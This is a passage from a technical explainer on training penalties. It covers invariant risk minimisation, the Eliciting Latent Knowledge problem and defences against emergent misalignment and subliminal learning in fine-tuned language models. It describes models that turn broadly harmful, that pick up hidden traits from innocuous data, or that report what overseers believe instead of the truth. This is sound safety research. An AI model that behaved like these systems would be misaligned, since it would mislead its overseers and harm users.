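A large λ causes a different problem, because a model can avoid the penalty by ignoring its input. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) measured losses of 0.36 in training and 1.44 in the target environment for plain training on coloured digits, close to the calculated values. With the IRM penalty added in the usual way, the loss was 0.69 in both, which is the loss from giving every picture a probability of 50%. Such a model gives every input a score of zero, and multiplying zero by t changes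 nothing, so the slope of the loss that the penalty measures is zero in any environment.

In the ideal calculation, the shape model also has zero slope and a lower loss, so the objective prefers it. The search was probably at fault, which would make this an optimisation error in Meek's terms. A more elaborate method, which adjusts the penalty's strength during training, brought the training loss to 0.62, but the loss in the target environment was still 0.69. A model that used the right feature from the start had a target loss of 0.58.

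The penalty works only if the environments differ in how often colour agrees with the label. If colour agreed with the label in 85% of the pictures in both, the plain model's slopes would also be zero, and no λ would remove its reliance on colour. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text classifiers, calls this variation crucial and creates it by building training sets in which the misleading clues have different strengths. With data collected in the ordinary way, the designer has to find a way to divide the data into environments that provides this variation.

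### Unwanted models that IRM accepts

The practical penalty is a much weaker test than the original condition because it checks only whether rescaling all the scores together would help, not whether changing some of them would. Kamath and colleagues (2021) examined this gap in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* and found that the practical version can do worse in new environments than plain training, even on simple problems modelled on the coloured digits.

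For example, suppose that shape now predicts the label correctly in 90% of cases, while colour does so in 80% of cases in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% in the target. The labels are 1 and −1, and the loss is the squared error. Suppose also that a model's output always has the sign of the label that shape predicts, with a magnitude of 0.956 when shape and colour agree and 0.294 when they disagree.

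| Model | Squared error, training | Squared error, target |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Outputs of 0.956 and 0.294 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| Shape only, outputs of 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The second model uses colour to decide how confident to be, yet its slope is zero in both training environments. Since it also has a lower training loss than the shape model, the objective favours it however large λ becomes. Adding environments with other colour frequencies would not expose it either. In this example the slope is a straight-line function of how often colour is right, so if it is zero at two frequencies it is zero at all of them. The full condition would reject the model, because the best output when the clues agree is 0.95 in one environment and 0.93 in the other. (All three models classify by shape when the clues disagree, so they are equally accurate. Only their confidence differs.)

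*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld et al., 2020) proves that a model can also look invariant on nearly all the training data and still use the misleading features elsewhere. Suppose there are 100 such features, each with a standard deviation of 1 around an average that depends on the environment and the class. Almost every input then lies about 10 units from its group's average, and only about 0.3% lie more than 12 units away. A model that gives the ideal invariant answer within 12 units of any training average and the plain-training answer everywhere else would therefore look invariant on nearly all the training data.

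The penalty is very small for such a model, because the bound that Rosenfeld and colleagues derive shrinks with the square of the small share of inputs outside the 12-unit limit. If a new environment's average is 20 units from every training average, a typical input there lies about 22 units from the nearest one, so the model gives nearly every input the same answer as plain training would. The theorem proves that this model exists, but not that training will find it. Still, a penalty close to zero is poor evidence that the model will behave the same way in a very different environment.

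*Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng et al., 2026) states that whether IRM recovers the right features also depends on how many environments and misleading features there are. It describes a later variant, V-REx, as more stable in practice. V-REx penalises the variance of the losses across environments instead of their slopes. In the coloured-digits example, plain training gives losses of 0.29 and 0.42 in the two environments, while the shape model gives 0.56 in both, so V-REx would also favour shape if λ were large enough.

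### Choosing λ without the target environment

The designer still has to choose λ. In the coloured-digits example, validating on held-out pictures from the training environments would select a λ of zero, because plain training reaches 85% accuracy on them, against 75% with the penalty. Holding out one whole environment for validation would not help, because colour predicts the label better than shape does in both. A few hundred pictures from the target environment would be enough to choose λ, but the method is meant for cases where the designer has none.

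*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method for this kind of problem is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. The paper introduces DomainBed, a test suite with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three ways of selecting a model. In its experiments, carefully implemented plain training matched or beat the best results on all the datasets. This is consistent with the calculations above, since the misleading features in real collections may be weaker than the colours, or may not vary usefully between the training environments. But it means some of the gains claimed for special penalties came from unequal comparisons.

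*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports the same difficulty within a single training run. Versions of the network that did well on validation data from the training environments often did badly in the test environment, and the researchers believe that misleading correlations in the validation data were a major reason. Under DomainBed's rules, researchers who use the test environment to choose settings should disclose it.

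The same problem recurs in later work on new kinds of model. Cheng et al. note that researchers designed these methods mainly for classifying images or tabular data, and that none had been adapted to fine-tuning language models that generate text. Reasoning models add a practical obstacle, because the designer has to decide what counts as an environment for a piece of reasoning.

### A reporter for what a model knows

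The designer of the coloured-digits classifier could recognise a wrong answer, but people sometimes cannot. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, considers such cases through the hypothetical example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor uses a camera recording and a planned series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out the plan whose video looks best.

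Some plans would let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, yet the predicted video would look perfect. To predict that video correctly, the predictor may have to represent the tampering in its internal state. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge. They propose training a reporter, an additional output that reads the internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

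The labels for the reporter come from people, who answer only questions about situations simple enough to be sure of. At least two reporters fit these labels: the direct translator, which converts the predictor's internal state into the terms of the question, and the human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Both give the same answers as long as the people are right. If a plan fools the camera, the translator's answer would be that the diamond is gone, while the simulator's would be that it is safe. If the labels contain any human mistakes, the simulator fits them better than the translator does.

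More labels of the same kind cannot separate the two, so Christiano and colleagues look for a penalty R that can:

reporter's loss on the questions + λ R(reporter)

Because the losses are equal, any λ above zero selects whichever reporter has the smaller R. So the designer has to find an R that is always smaller for the translator. Christiano and colleagues test each idea by trying to describe a possible world where it fails, without asking how likely that world is. To keep the analysis simple, they assume that both the predictor and the human make inferences with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities.

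**Complexity.** The human simulator must model how people understand the world, whereas the translator needs only a dictionary that maps each human concept to where it appears in the predictor. A penalty on complexity, such as weight decay, might therefore favour the translator, but it can fail when the predictor is very large. Suppose that a simulator takes 10 million parameters and a dictionary takes 1% as many parameters as the predictor. The penalty then favours the translator only while the predictor has fewer than a billion parameters. If the predictor represented the vault as individual atoms, even the dictionary entry for "diamond" would be long. Possibly, people would answer with the help of AI tools that improve along with the predictor, so the simulator would have to grow too, but it is unclear whether it would grow as fast as the dictionary.

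**Computation.** The simulator has to reason through the human model for every question, while the translator can look up conclusions the predictor has already reached, so a penalty on computing time might favour the translator even when the predictor is large. This fails if the human reasoning needed for the training questions is easy. The simulator's computing time then stays fixed as the predictor grows, but a translator for a predictor with 10¹³ variables may have to look up a great many of them. Christiano and colleagues consider this more promising than a penalty on complexity, because a training set with hard enough questions might give the translator a lasting advantage. They do not know how to build such a training set, or how to make sure that no shortcut would speed up the simulator.

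A reporter can be penalised for depending on variables that the predictor computes late. The predictor computes its video last, and a simulator needs that video, but a translator could read the diamond's location from an earlier stage. The penalty covers all the computation needed to produce the variables the reporter reads, plus the reporter's own computation. The counterexample is a thief who first rigs the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, and later steals it only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will be stolen is not yet settled. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as either the diamond's safety or the human belief is settled can therefore stop earlier than an honest one and receive a lower penalty.

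*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers comparing the reporter's answers across many inputs. If two nearly identical plans both involve tampering, but the reporter mentions it only where a person could see it, the inconsistency shows that the reporter is a simulator. A more sophisticated simulator could keep its answers consistent, though perhaps only with a lot more computation. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a similar way to defeat one group of later proposals. A reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a random seed to choose one of the stories that fit the video. Its answers then depend on the internal state without revealing what the state represents.

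These counterexamples are imagined, and a penalty that fails in them may still work on real networks. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeats an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models to make systematic mistakes whenever the word "Bob" appeared in the question. They then fitted a linear probe, a very simple reporter, to the models' internal activations on questions without "Bob". The original experiment showed that such a probe could also recover the correct answers on the "Bob" questions. Limiting the reporter to a linear formula acts as a severe complexity penalty, and it can work here because the correct answer is easy to read from the activations. The vault example is a worry because the correct answer there might be harder to read.

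*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows more generally that a training method that does not favour one equally capable agent over another may produce an agent that simulates the evaluation process rather than an honest agent, even if every evaluation during training is correct. The result would not apply to a penalty that reliably favoured honesty, but nobody has yet shown how to write one for the general case.

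*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model on judgements from evaluators of varying quality, tells the model what quality of evaluator to expect, and then asks it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. The training data contains no ideal evaluator, so the method depends on how the model extrapolates from the imperfect ones.

### A penalty on harmful corrections

Even when the designer's aim is clear and measurable, a penalty's formula can penalise something slightly different. A concept-based model first predicts features that people can understand, such as the shape of a bird's bill, and then uses them to predict the label. An expert can correct a wrongly predicted concept, which ideally improves the label prediction. But correcting only some of the errors can make that prediction worse if a corrected error had been offsetting one that remains.

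Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, point out that users rarely check every concept, so the effect of partial corrections matters. They proposed a penalty for training models to avoid this harm. If Δℓ is the change in one example's loss after one more correction, the penalty is

λ · average of max(0, Δℓ)

The designer has to supply the correct concepts for the training examples. The penalty is meant to stop corrections from raising the average loss, but its formula penalises every individual rise. If correcting one concept lowers the loss by 0.3 for eight birds out of ten and raises it by 0.2 for the other two, the average loss falls by 0.2, but the penalty is still 0.04. Training can reduce this penalty by making the model respond less to all corrections, including the eight useful ones.

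Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) audited this penalty in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, using CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. They created 80 sets of 50 concepts and trained matching models on each set with and without the penalty, at its published weight of 100. They then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. After a standard adjustment of the models' confidence, the penalty had the following average effects across the sets.

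| Measure | Change with the penalty |
|---|---|
| Orders in which some partial correction raised the average loss | −39.5 percentage points |
| Largest rise in average loss after a partial correction | −0.0039 |
| Loss before any correction | +0.0049 |
| Loss after some corrections | +0.0047 |
| Loss after all corrections | +0.0054 |

All three losses were higher with the penalty in every one of the 80 sets, although the penalty appears to have worked in the first two rows and accuracy before correction fell by only 0.06 percentage points. The penalised models looked less harmful mainly because harm is measured from the uncorrected prediction, which had become worse. The increases in loss are small, but their consistency makes chance an unlikely explanation. The sets are not independent experiments, however, because they shared the same image features and training recipe.

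Lai and colleagues next measured how much of the penalty fell on steps that lowered the average loss. On the training images, the share was 83% for models trained with the penalty. This could partly be because training had already removed the steps that raised the average loss, but the share was still 40% for models trained without the penalty.

To isolate the mismatch, the researchers simulated 200,000 cases with three independent yes-or-no concepts and a label that depended on them. For the model with the lowest loss, every correction step reduced the average loss by at least 0.011. The penalty therefore had no average harm to remove, but it was still 0.064 because the loss rose in some individual cases.

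With λ = 1, the per-example penalty raised the loss by 0.005 before correction, 0.011 during it and 0.019 afterwards. At λ = 10 and above, the model made no use of the concepts and gave every case a probability of 50%, with a loss of 0.693. The IRM penalty produced the same collapse on coloured digits. A penalty on increases in the average loss, max(0, average of Δℓ), left the best model unchanged.

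On the bird photographs, much of the penalty's apparent benefit could be achieved without it. Lai and colleagues took the models trained without the penalty and multiplied their response to every correction by a single number, typically 0.13. The scaled models matched the penalised models' largest partial harm and had a lower loss before, during and after correction. Weaker penalties, with weights of 1 and 3, achieved 10% and 28% of the reduction in harm without measurably changing the loss after partial corrections, but that loss rose at weights of 10 and above.

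The audit found a similar pattern with a different training objective on breast ultrasound images, where the concepts describe a lump and the label is whether it is malignant. One group of models minimised the average loss over possible corrections, and the other minimised the worst-case loss. Lai and colleagues compared the two groups, starting from the same uncorrected predictions, in 21 combinations of training and test data. Worst-case training reduced the harm from corrections in every combination, but always reduced their benefit by more. On the largest dataset, harm fell by 0.039 and benefit by 0.073.

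These clinical models predicted the concepts poorly, and the extra loss in performance disappeared for patients whose concepts they mostly predicted correctly. In a separate test on 146 held-out cases, the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

On the bird photographs, Lai and colleagues also tried replacing the penalty with the ordinary loss on partly corrected examples. This did not reduce the measured harm at any strength, but it lowered the loss after partial corrections by 0.005 to 0.007.

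## Keeping a fine-tuned language model from learning more than was meant

Companies often adapt a language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a few thousand examples of the answers they want. The model may learn those answers but also change in ways that none of the examples show. Researchers have described two such effects.

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on narrowly harmful answers makes it harmful in general. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered it when they trained a model to answer ordinary programming requests with code that contained hidden security flaws. The model's answers to questions unrelated to code then sometimes included racist and sexist views or suggestions of self-harm.

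In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait of its teacher from data that seem unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues had a teacher model that preferred owls write sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The same procedure can pass on harmful behaviour.

### Why the labels permit both outcomes

Fine-tuning minimises the loss on the answers in the dataset. A model that gives harmful advice only about medicine fits a set of harmful medical answers as well as a model that gives harmful advice about everything. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) cites Soligo and colleagues' explanation that training tends to produce the second model because becoming harmful in general takes a smaller change to the parameters than becoming harmful on one subject, and the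 result is more stable.

A small invented model shows how fine-tuning on one subject can change answers on others. Suppose the score for a harmful answer is −4 + g + m on medical questions and −4 + g on all others, and the logistic function turns scores into probabilities. Before fine-tuning, g and m are zero and about 2% of answers are harmful on any subject. Training on harmful medical answers raises the medical score to 2, which makes 88% of medical answers harmful. Because g and m affect that score equally, gradient descent raises each to 3. The score on other subjects becomes −1, so 27% of those answers are harmful as well. Setting g to 0 and m to 6 would fit the labels equally well, but the squared length of that change is 36 instead of 18.

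In subliminal learning, the labels contain evidence of the trait that a reader cannot see. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measure this evidence by the preference gap, which is the log probability of an answer under the biased instruction ("you love owls") minus its average log probability under neutral instructions. For answers that the biased teacher wrote, the expected gap equals the average KL divergence between the biased and neutral distributions, so it is positive whenever the instruction changes the distribution of answers.

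Suppose the teacher chooses between two numbers, and the owl instruction raises the probability of the first from 50% to 55%. The expected gap is only 0.005 per answer, but over 10,000 answers the gaps add up to about 50. The owl instruction therefore explains the dataset overwhelmingly better than a neutral one, even after every mention of owls is deleted.

A single example has little effect. Liu and colleagues found correlations of only 0.05 to 0.27 between an example's gap and the change it caused in one training step. They then sorted the examples into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group. A group's average gap correlated at 0.77 to 0.85 with how far its student had moved towards the trait after 200 steps.

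The model the student starts from also matters. A Qwen student preferred owls 10.4% of the time after training on numbers from a Qwen teacher that preferred owls, compared with about 1% when the teacher was Llama and 2% when it was Gemma. Numbers associated with owls in one model may not be associated with them in another.

### Penalties on distance from the original model

Kaczér and colleagues compared five defences that a company could apply while it fine-tunes a customer's model. They used four datasets, one of insecure code and three of subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice, with 5,400 training examples each. After fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, they asked each model 24 open-ended questions unrelated to the training data and 30 new questions from the training domain.

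Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. A good defence lowers misalignment on the general questions but not in the training domain, where the harmful advice represents whatever the customer wants the model to learn. The test is demanding because the behaviour to keep and the behaviour to prevent are so similar.

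The first defence is a KL penalty. Training minimises

loss on the labels + λ · D(new model, original model)

where D is the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next token, computed on the fine-tuning examples. The method assumes that the original model is safe. On medical data, the 7-billion-parameter model gave these results.

| λ | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, medical questions |
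|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.75% | 51.73% |
| 0.01 | 15.38% | 53.43% |
| 0.03 | 10.25% | 52.53% |
| 0.1 | 1.58% | 35.77% |
| 0.3 | 0.00% | 6.60% |
| 1 | 0.00% | 0.79% |

A λ of 0.03 roughly halved general misalignment without reducing the trained behaviour. At 0.1, the value Kaczér and colleagues chose for their main comparison, general misalignment almost disappeared, but the model also lost about a third of what it was supposed to learn.

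The invented model has the same pattern. A penalty computed on medical questions restricts the sum g + m, but not how that sum is split between g and m. Holding the sum at 4 instead of 6 cuts the rate of harmful answers from 88% to 50% on medical questions and from 27% to 12% on other subjects. The second drop is proportionally larger because those answers started from a lower score.

A KL penalty can also prevent a model from learning a harmless task if the right answers are very unlikely under the original model. Kaczér and colleagues tested this with arithmetic in which the operators change meaning. In the easiest altered version, plus and times trade places, so 4 + 2 equals 8. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% accuracy, but with the KL penalty accuracy stayed at zero. The two harder versions gave similar results. When the operators kept their usual meaning, the penalised model scored 48.2%,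 compared with 37% for ordinary fine-tuning.

The penalty did no such damage on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The original model answered none of them correctly, ordinary fine-tuning reached 41.6%, and adding the KL penalty reached 44.6%. This task may require less change to the original model than it seems to, because the answers can be copied from a given text. Kaczér and colleagues leave open how much the penalty would hinder real customers.

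The second defence, called LDIFS, penalises changes in the model's internal features instead of its output:

loss on the labels + λ · ‖features of new model − features of original model‖²

The features are the activations at every fifth layer. The penalty made almost no difference to general misalignment or to the trained behaviour at any λ from 0.01 to 1. Since it barely affected even the trained behaviour, it was probably too weak to constrain the model, and a much larger λ might give a different result.

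Most of the scores in this comparison come from single runs, so small differences mean little. For example, Kaczér and colleagues report general misalignment after legal training with a λ of 0.1 as 2.21% in one place and 2.96% in another.

### Preventive steering and inoculation prompting

Two other defences supply the bad trait from outside during training, so the model has less reason to develop it. In preventive steering, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, the designer first asks the model the same questions under an "evil" instruction and a "helpful" one. The average difference in the activations at some layer gives a persona vector e. During training, the activations h at that layer become

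h + α · e

where α sets the strength. The designer removes the vector once training ends.

In the invented model, the vector adds 4 to the score. Training then has to add only 2 to reach the same medical score, so g and m each rise by 1. Once the vector is removed, 12% of medical answers and 5% of answers on other subjects are harmful. The method therefore also prevents much of the trained behaviour. In the experiment on medical data, steering lowered general misalignment in the smaller model to 0.17% and the trained behaviour to 29.67%. In the larger model, the trained behaviour fell from 64.33% to 3.20%.

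In inoculation prompting, the designer adds an instruction to the training examples that tells the model to behave in the unwanted way. Tan and colleagues and Wichers and colleagues proposed the method in two 2025 papers, both called *Inoculation prompting*. Kaczér and colleagues used the instruction "You are an evil, malicious assistant." The labels stay the same, but harmful advice that would be a wrong answer to a patient's question is now what the instruction calls for. The model can therefore learn to be harmful when told to be, and the designer leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

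Suppose the instruction adds 4 to the score in the invented model, as the vector did. The variables g and m and a stronger response to the instruction now each contribute 0.67 of the remaining 2 points. Without the instruction, about 3% of answers on other subjects and 6% of medical answers are harmful. An instruction that the model largely ignores would contribute less, so training would have to change g and m more.

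That may explain why the method worked better on the larger model. With medical data, inoculation prompting only halved general misalignment in the smaller model, to 9.75%, and left the trained behaviour intact. In the larger model it reduced general misalignment from 35.42% to 5.79% and the trained behaviour from 64.33% to 44.59%.

Neither method hurt performance on the benign tasks that used fixed examples. On the Faroese questions, steering raised average accuracy over five runs from 40.7% to 48.9%. Kaczér and colleagues suggest that the vector may reduce overfitting, but they do not know why it helped.

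Steering failed, however, when they trained a model with 3 billion parameters on school mathematics by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives rewards for good ones. Averaged over three runs, accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a defence, stayed at 66% with a mild steering vector and fell to 38% with a strong one. This is probably because the vector distorts the answers the model writes, so few earn a high reward. In ordinary fine-tuning, the answers come from the dataset, so the vector cannot spoil them. With the inoculation prompt, accuracy still rose to 91%. With a KL penalty, it was 88% at a weight of 0.1 and 61% at a weight of 1.

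### Interleaved data

The fifth defence changes the data rather than the objective. The designer adds harmless questions, paired with good answers, to the fine-tuning set. In the invented model, these examples cover the other subjects, where only g affects the score. If they hold g near zero, training has to raise m to 6, and the language model learns the medical behaviour without becoming harmful elsewhere.

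Kaczér and colleagues first chose the extra examples at random from WildGuardMix, a collection of mostly synthetic conversations. They then tried selecting the examples most likely to prevent misalignment.

1. Fine-tune several models to be misaligned, without using the dataset that needs the defence.
2. For each candidate example, compute the average loss of the misaligned models, L₁, and the loss of the original model, L₀.
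3. Rank the examples by (L₁ − L₀) / (L₀ + ε), where ε is a small number that stops examples with an unusually low L₀ from dominating the ranking.
4. Remove answers that refuse a request, and add the highest-ranked of the rest.

If the original model has a loss of 0.5 on some answer and the misaligned models average 0.8, the score is about 0.6. The last step is needed because refusals rank highly but make the fine-tuned model's answers to general questions less coherent.

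The results for the smaller model on medical data were as follows, with extra examples equal to 5% of the fine-tuning set.

| Defence | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Misaligned, medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75% | 11.21% | 51.73% |
| KL penalty | 1.58% | 0.54% | 35.77% |
| Feature-distance penalty | 20.21% | 11.08% | 51.27% |
| Preventive steering | 0.17% | 1.88% | 29.67% |
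| Inoculation prompting | 9.75% | 4.75% | 52.47% |
| Random extra data | 4.42% | 13.33% | 52.00% |
| Selected extra data | 1.48% | 10.62% | 52.35% |

Selected data reduced general misalignment by an average of 94% across the four datasets and kept the trained behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues therefore consider it the best of the methods overall, although steering and the KL penalty produced far fewer incoherent answers.

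Incoherence also affects the misalignment score, because an incoherent answer cannot count as misaligned. With random extra data, 26% of the smaller model's general answers were incoherent after security training, compared with 19% without a defence. Part of the apparent improvement could therefore come from harmful answers becoming incoherent.

The advantage of selection was also less clear in the larger model. With 5% extra data, general misalignment after legal training was 4.01% with selected examples and 3.21% with random ones. Adding ten times as much selected data reduced it to 0.25%. A simpler alternative, which requires no misaligned models, is to have the original model answer random questions. In the larger model, this protected about as well as random data on most of the datasets and led to far fewer incoherent answers.

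### A penalty on one direction

A KL penalty restricts every change in the output, but the designer may want to prevent only one. Liu and colleagues developed a narrower penalty for subliminal learning. They begin with a fixed set of questions and possible answers, some of which express the trait. By comparing the original model's log probabilities for these answers under biased and neutral instructions, they find the combination that best separates the two. During training, they measure how far this combination has moved from its original value. If the movement is d, the penalty is

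λ · [max(0, d − h)² + max(0, −h − d)²]

It is zero while d stays between −h and h, so it does not affect training within that range. They set h based on how much the original model's results vary between questions.

They compared this with a KL penalty on a Qwen student that learned from number sequences written by a malicious teacher.

| Method | Misaligned answers | Accuracy on the number task |
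|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 29.55% | 99.9% |
| KL penalty, λ = 1 | 20.06% | 96.4% |
| KL penalty, λ = 2 | 9.87% | 91.1% |
| KL penalty, λ = 5 | 3.57% | 87.6% |
| Penalty on one direction | 6.45% | 99.9% |

The narrow penalty removed most of the misalignment with almost no loss of accuracy. Misalignment varied considerably between runs, with standard deviations of 5.25 points for the narrow penalty and 3.19 for the strongest KL penalty, so it is uncertain which of the two reduced misalignment more. The difference in accuracy is much clearer.

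However, this accuracy is measured on the training sequences. Many of the teacher's numbers were chosen by chance, so a student can get 99.9% of them right only by memorising them. The KL penalty's lower score may reflect less memorisation as well as any loss of useful skill. The narrow penalty also lowered this accuracy by about 4 points on a Llama student in the tests with animal preferences.

The strength of the narrow penalty hardly mattered when it was used against the owl preference. Any λ from 0.01 to 0.2 kept the preference at about 2%, compared with 20% without a penalty. The training loss on the number labels barely depends on the student's preference for owls, so a weak penalty is enough to keep it low.

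Two further experiments tested whether the penalty needs the correct direction. Penalising a random direction at right angles to the owl direction reduced the owl preference only from 15.4% to 13.0%. But penalising a direction computed from shuffled animal labels reduced it to 2.6%, almost as low as the 2.0% with the correct direction, even though the measured movement towards owls remained much larger than with the correct direction. The penalty may therefore work partly by restricting answers about animals in general.

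### BLOCK-EM and the return of misalignment

*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) uses a narrow penalty against emergent misalignment. The method relies on a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes a language model's activations as a combination of tens of thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. The first step is to identify which of these features cause misalignment.

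1. Fine-tune a copy of the model until it is misaligned, and find the features whose activity changed most.
2. Strengthen each candidate in the original model to see whether it causes misalignment, and reverse it in the misaligned copy to see whether that repairs the model.
3. Rank the features by how much they can do without making more than about 10% of answers incoherent, and keep the best.

Fine-tuning then starts again from the original model with a penalty on the 20 chosen features. If zₖ is the activity of feature k and zₖ⁰ its activity in the original model, the penalty for a feature that promotes misalignment is

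λ · max(0, zₖ − zₖ⁰)²

For features that misaligned training weakens, the sign is reversed. The penalty is therefore zero unless a feature moves in the harmful direction.

In the main experiment, Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained Llama-3.1-8B to give bad financial advice, which made 40% of its answers to general questions misaligned. A penalty weight (λ) of 1,000 reduced this to 21% with almost no increase in incoherence. A λ of 100,000 reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were then incoherent. The penalty applies to squared changes in activity, so these values of λ are not comparable with those of a KL penalty. Changes in the layers after the penalised one could partly offset the penalty's effect, and freezing those layers brought misalignment down to 3% with little extra incoherence.

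The features found with financial advice also worked for health, legal, career, educational and automotive advice and for insecure code. One setting reduced misalignment by an average of 93% over six domains. Incoherent answers increased by 2.7 percentage points, and the trained behaviour fell by 4% of its original level. Penalising random features did not have this effect. The method gave a better trade-off than a KL penalty, inoculation prompting or steering, but Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not compare it with interleaved data.

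These results come from one pass through the training data. When training continued for more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations. The features' meaning might have changed, the later layers might have changed in a way that avoided the penalty, or the model might have begun to use other features in the same layer or an earlier one.

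The first explanation seems unlikely, because the autoencoder still described the activations well. Freezing the later layers did not stop the misalignment from returning, so the model did not need to change them to recover the behaviour. Replacing the activations at the penalised layer with those of the original model, as the fine-tuned model wrote each word, eliminated the misalignment, so the cause was already present at that layer. A new search found other features there that could produce misalignment, and penalising these as well kept misalignment lower.

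The labels can explain this return. Fine-tuning still favours any small change that produces the harmful answers, and the penalty covers only 20 of the ways to make such a change. With more steps, training has more chances to reach one of the others.

### A KL weight that decays over time

The weight of a penalty can also vary during training. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) hold the weight of a KL penalty at 1 for the first of three passes through the data, then reduce it steadily to zero. They call this liminal training.

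A constant penalty continues to pull the model away from the labels. For a flexible model and the version of the KL divergence they use, the best prediction is

(label + λ · original prediction) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the model weights the label and its original prediction equally. (Yanagisawa and colleagues also smooth both sets of probabilities, which changes the exact mixture.) As λ falls to zero, the weight on the original prediction also falls to zero, and the model can learn the task more fully.

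They tested this on five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using teachers that preferred particular animals. When the teachers wrote number sequences, ordinary fine-tuning raised the average probability of naming the teacher's animal by 3.0 percentage points, and liminal training raised it by 0.2. When the teachers wrote solutions to mathematics problems, the increases were 3.3 and 0.85 points. Mathematics accuracy rose by an average of 23.0 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 22.2 with liminal training, although Llama's gain was about 7 points smaller with liminal training.

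In another test, a teacher solved mathematics problems in French. The researchers then asked the student unrelated questions in English and counted how many it answered in French. They compared several schedules for the penalty.

| Schedule | Answers in French | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| No penalty | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| Constant penalty | 4.3% | 38.2% |
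| First pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| First pass, then declining | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| Last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

The early penalties kept the student's answers in English and preserved most of the improvement in mathematics. The comparison of French answers favours them somewhat, because each percentage is an average over all of training and a penalty in the last pass cannot change the model's earlier answers. But this averaging does not explain why the late penalty also led to much lower accuracy in mathematics.

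Early stopping did not offer the same protection. In the tests with animal preferences, it usually stopped training near the end of the first pass, after the students had acquired the trait. In the French test, more than 90% of the answers were in French within the first 100 steps of ordinary fine-tuning.

Liminal training ends with the same objective as ordinary fine-tuning, so its benefit depends on the path training takes, and longer training without the penalty could undo it. This is a concern for emergent misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues trained a model under a KL penalty and found that a small amount of further training without it was enough for misalignment to spread. Yanagisawa and colleagues could not test their method on harmful traits because they failed to transmit misalignment reliably in the models they studied.

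### What each method has to know beforehand

The methods differ in how much the designer must know before fine-tuning starts.

| Method | What the designer needs | Main weakness found |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | A safe original model | Blocks wanted changes too |
| Feature-distance penalty | A safe original model | No effect at the weights tested |
| Decaying KL penalty | A safe original model and a schedule | Untested on misalignment |
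| Random extra data | Good answers on many subjects | More incoherent answers |
| Selected extra data | Good answers and several misaligned models | Less clear advantage in the larger model |
| Inoculation prompting | A description of the unwanted trait | Weak in the smaller model |
| Preventive steering | An instruction that brings out the trait | Prevents learning by reinforcement |
| Penalty on one direction | The trait and questions that reveal it | Covers only the chosen traits |
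| BLOCK-EM | A misaligned model and a sparse autoencoder | Misalignment returns with longer training |

A KL penalty requires the least knowledge from the designer and can limit traits that nobody has thought of, but it penalises wanted and unwanted changes alike. The narrow penalties can have almost no effect on how well the model learns the task because the designer has already specified what to prevent.

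What a designer learns about emergent misalignment in one domain can often be reused to prevent it in others. The features that BLOCK-EM found with financial advice also worked in other domains. Kaczér and colleagues protected a model against misalignment from insecure code with selected training examples. They chose these examples using misaligned models trained only on medical, legal and security advice. Misalignment from different datasets seems to have enough in common for this to work.

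Subliminal learning is harder to prepare for, because nothing visible in the data shows which trait to look for. Liu and colleagues suppressed an owl preference and malicious behaviour together by summing a penalty for each, but they had chosen the teacher's two traits themselves. They list large or unknown sets of traits as an open problem. Even a known trait can be hard to measure. Differently worded questions gave a consistent direction for owls, tigers and whales, but not for dogs.
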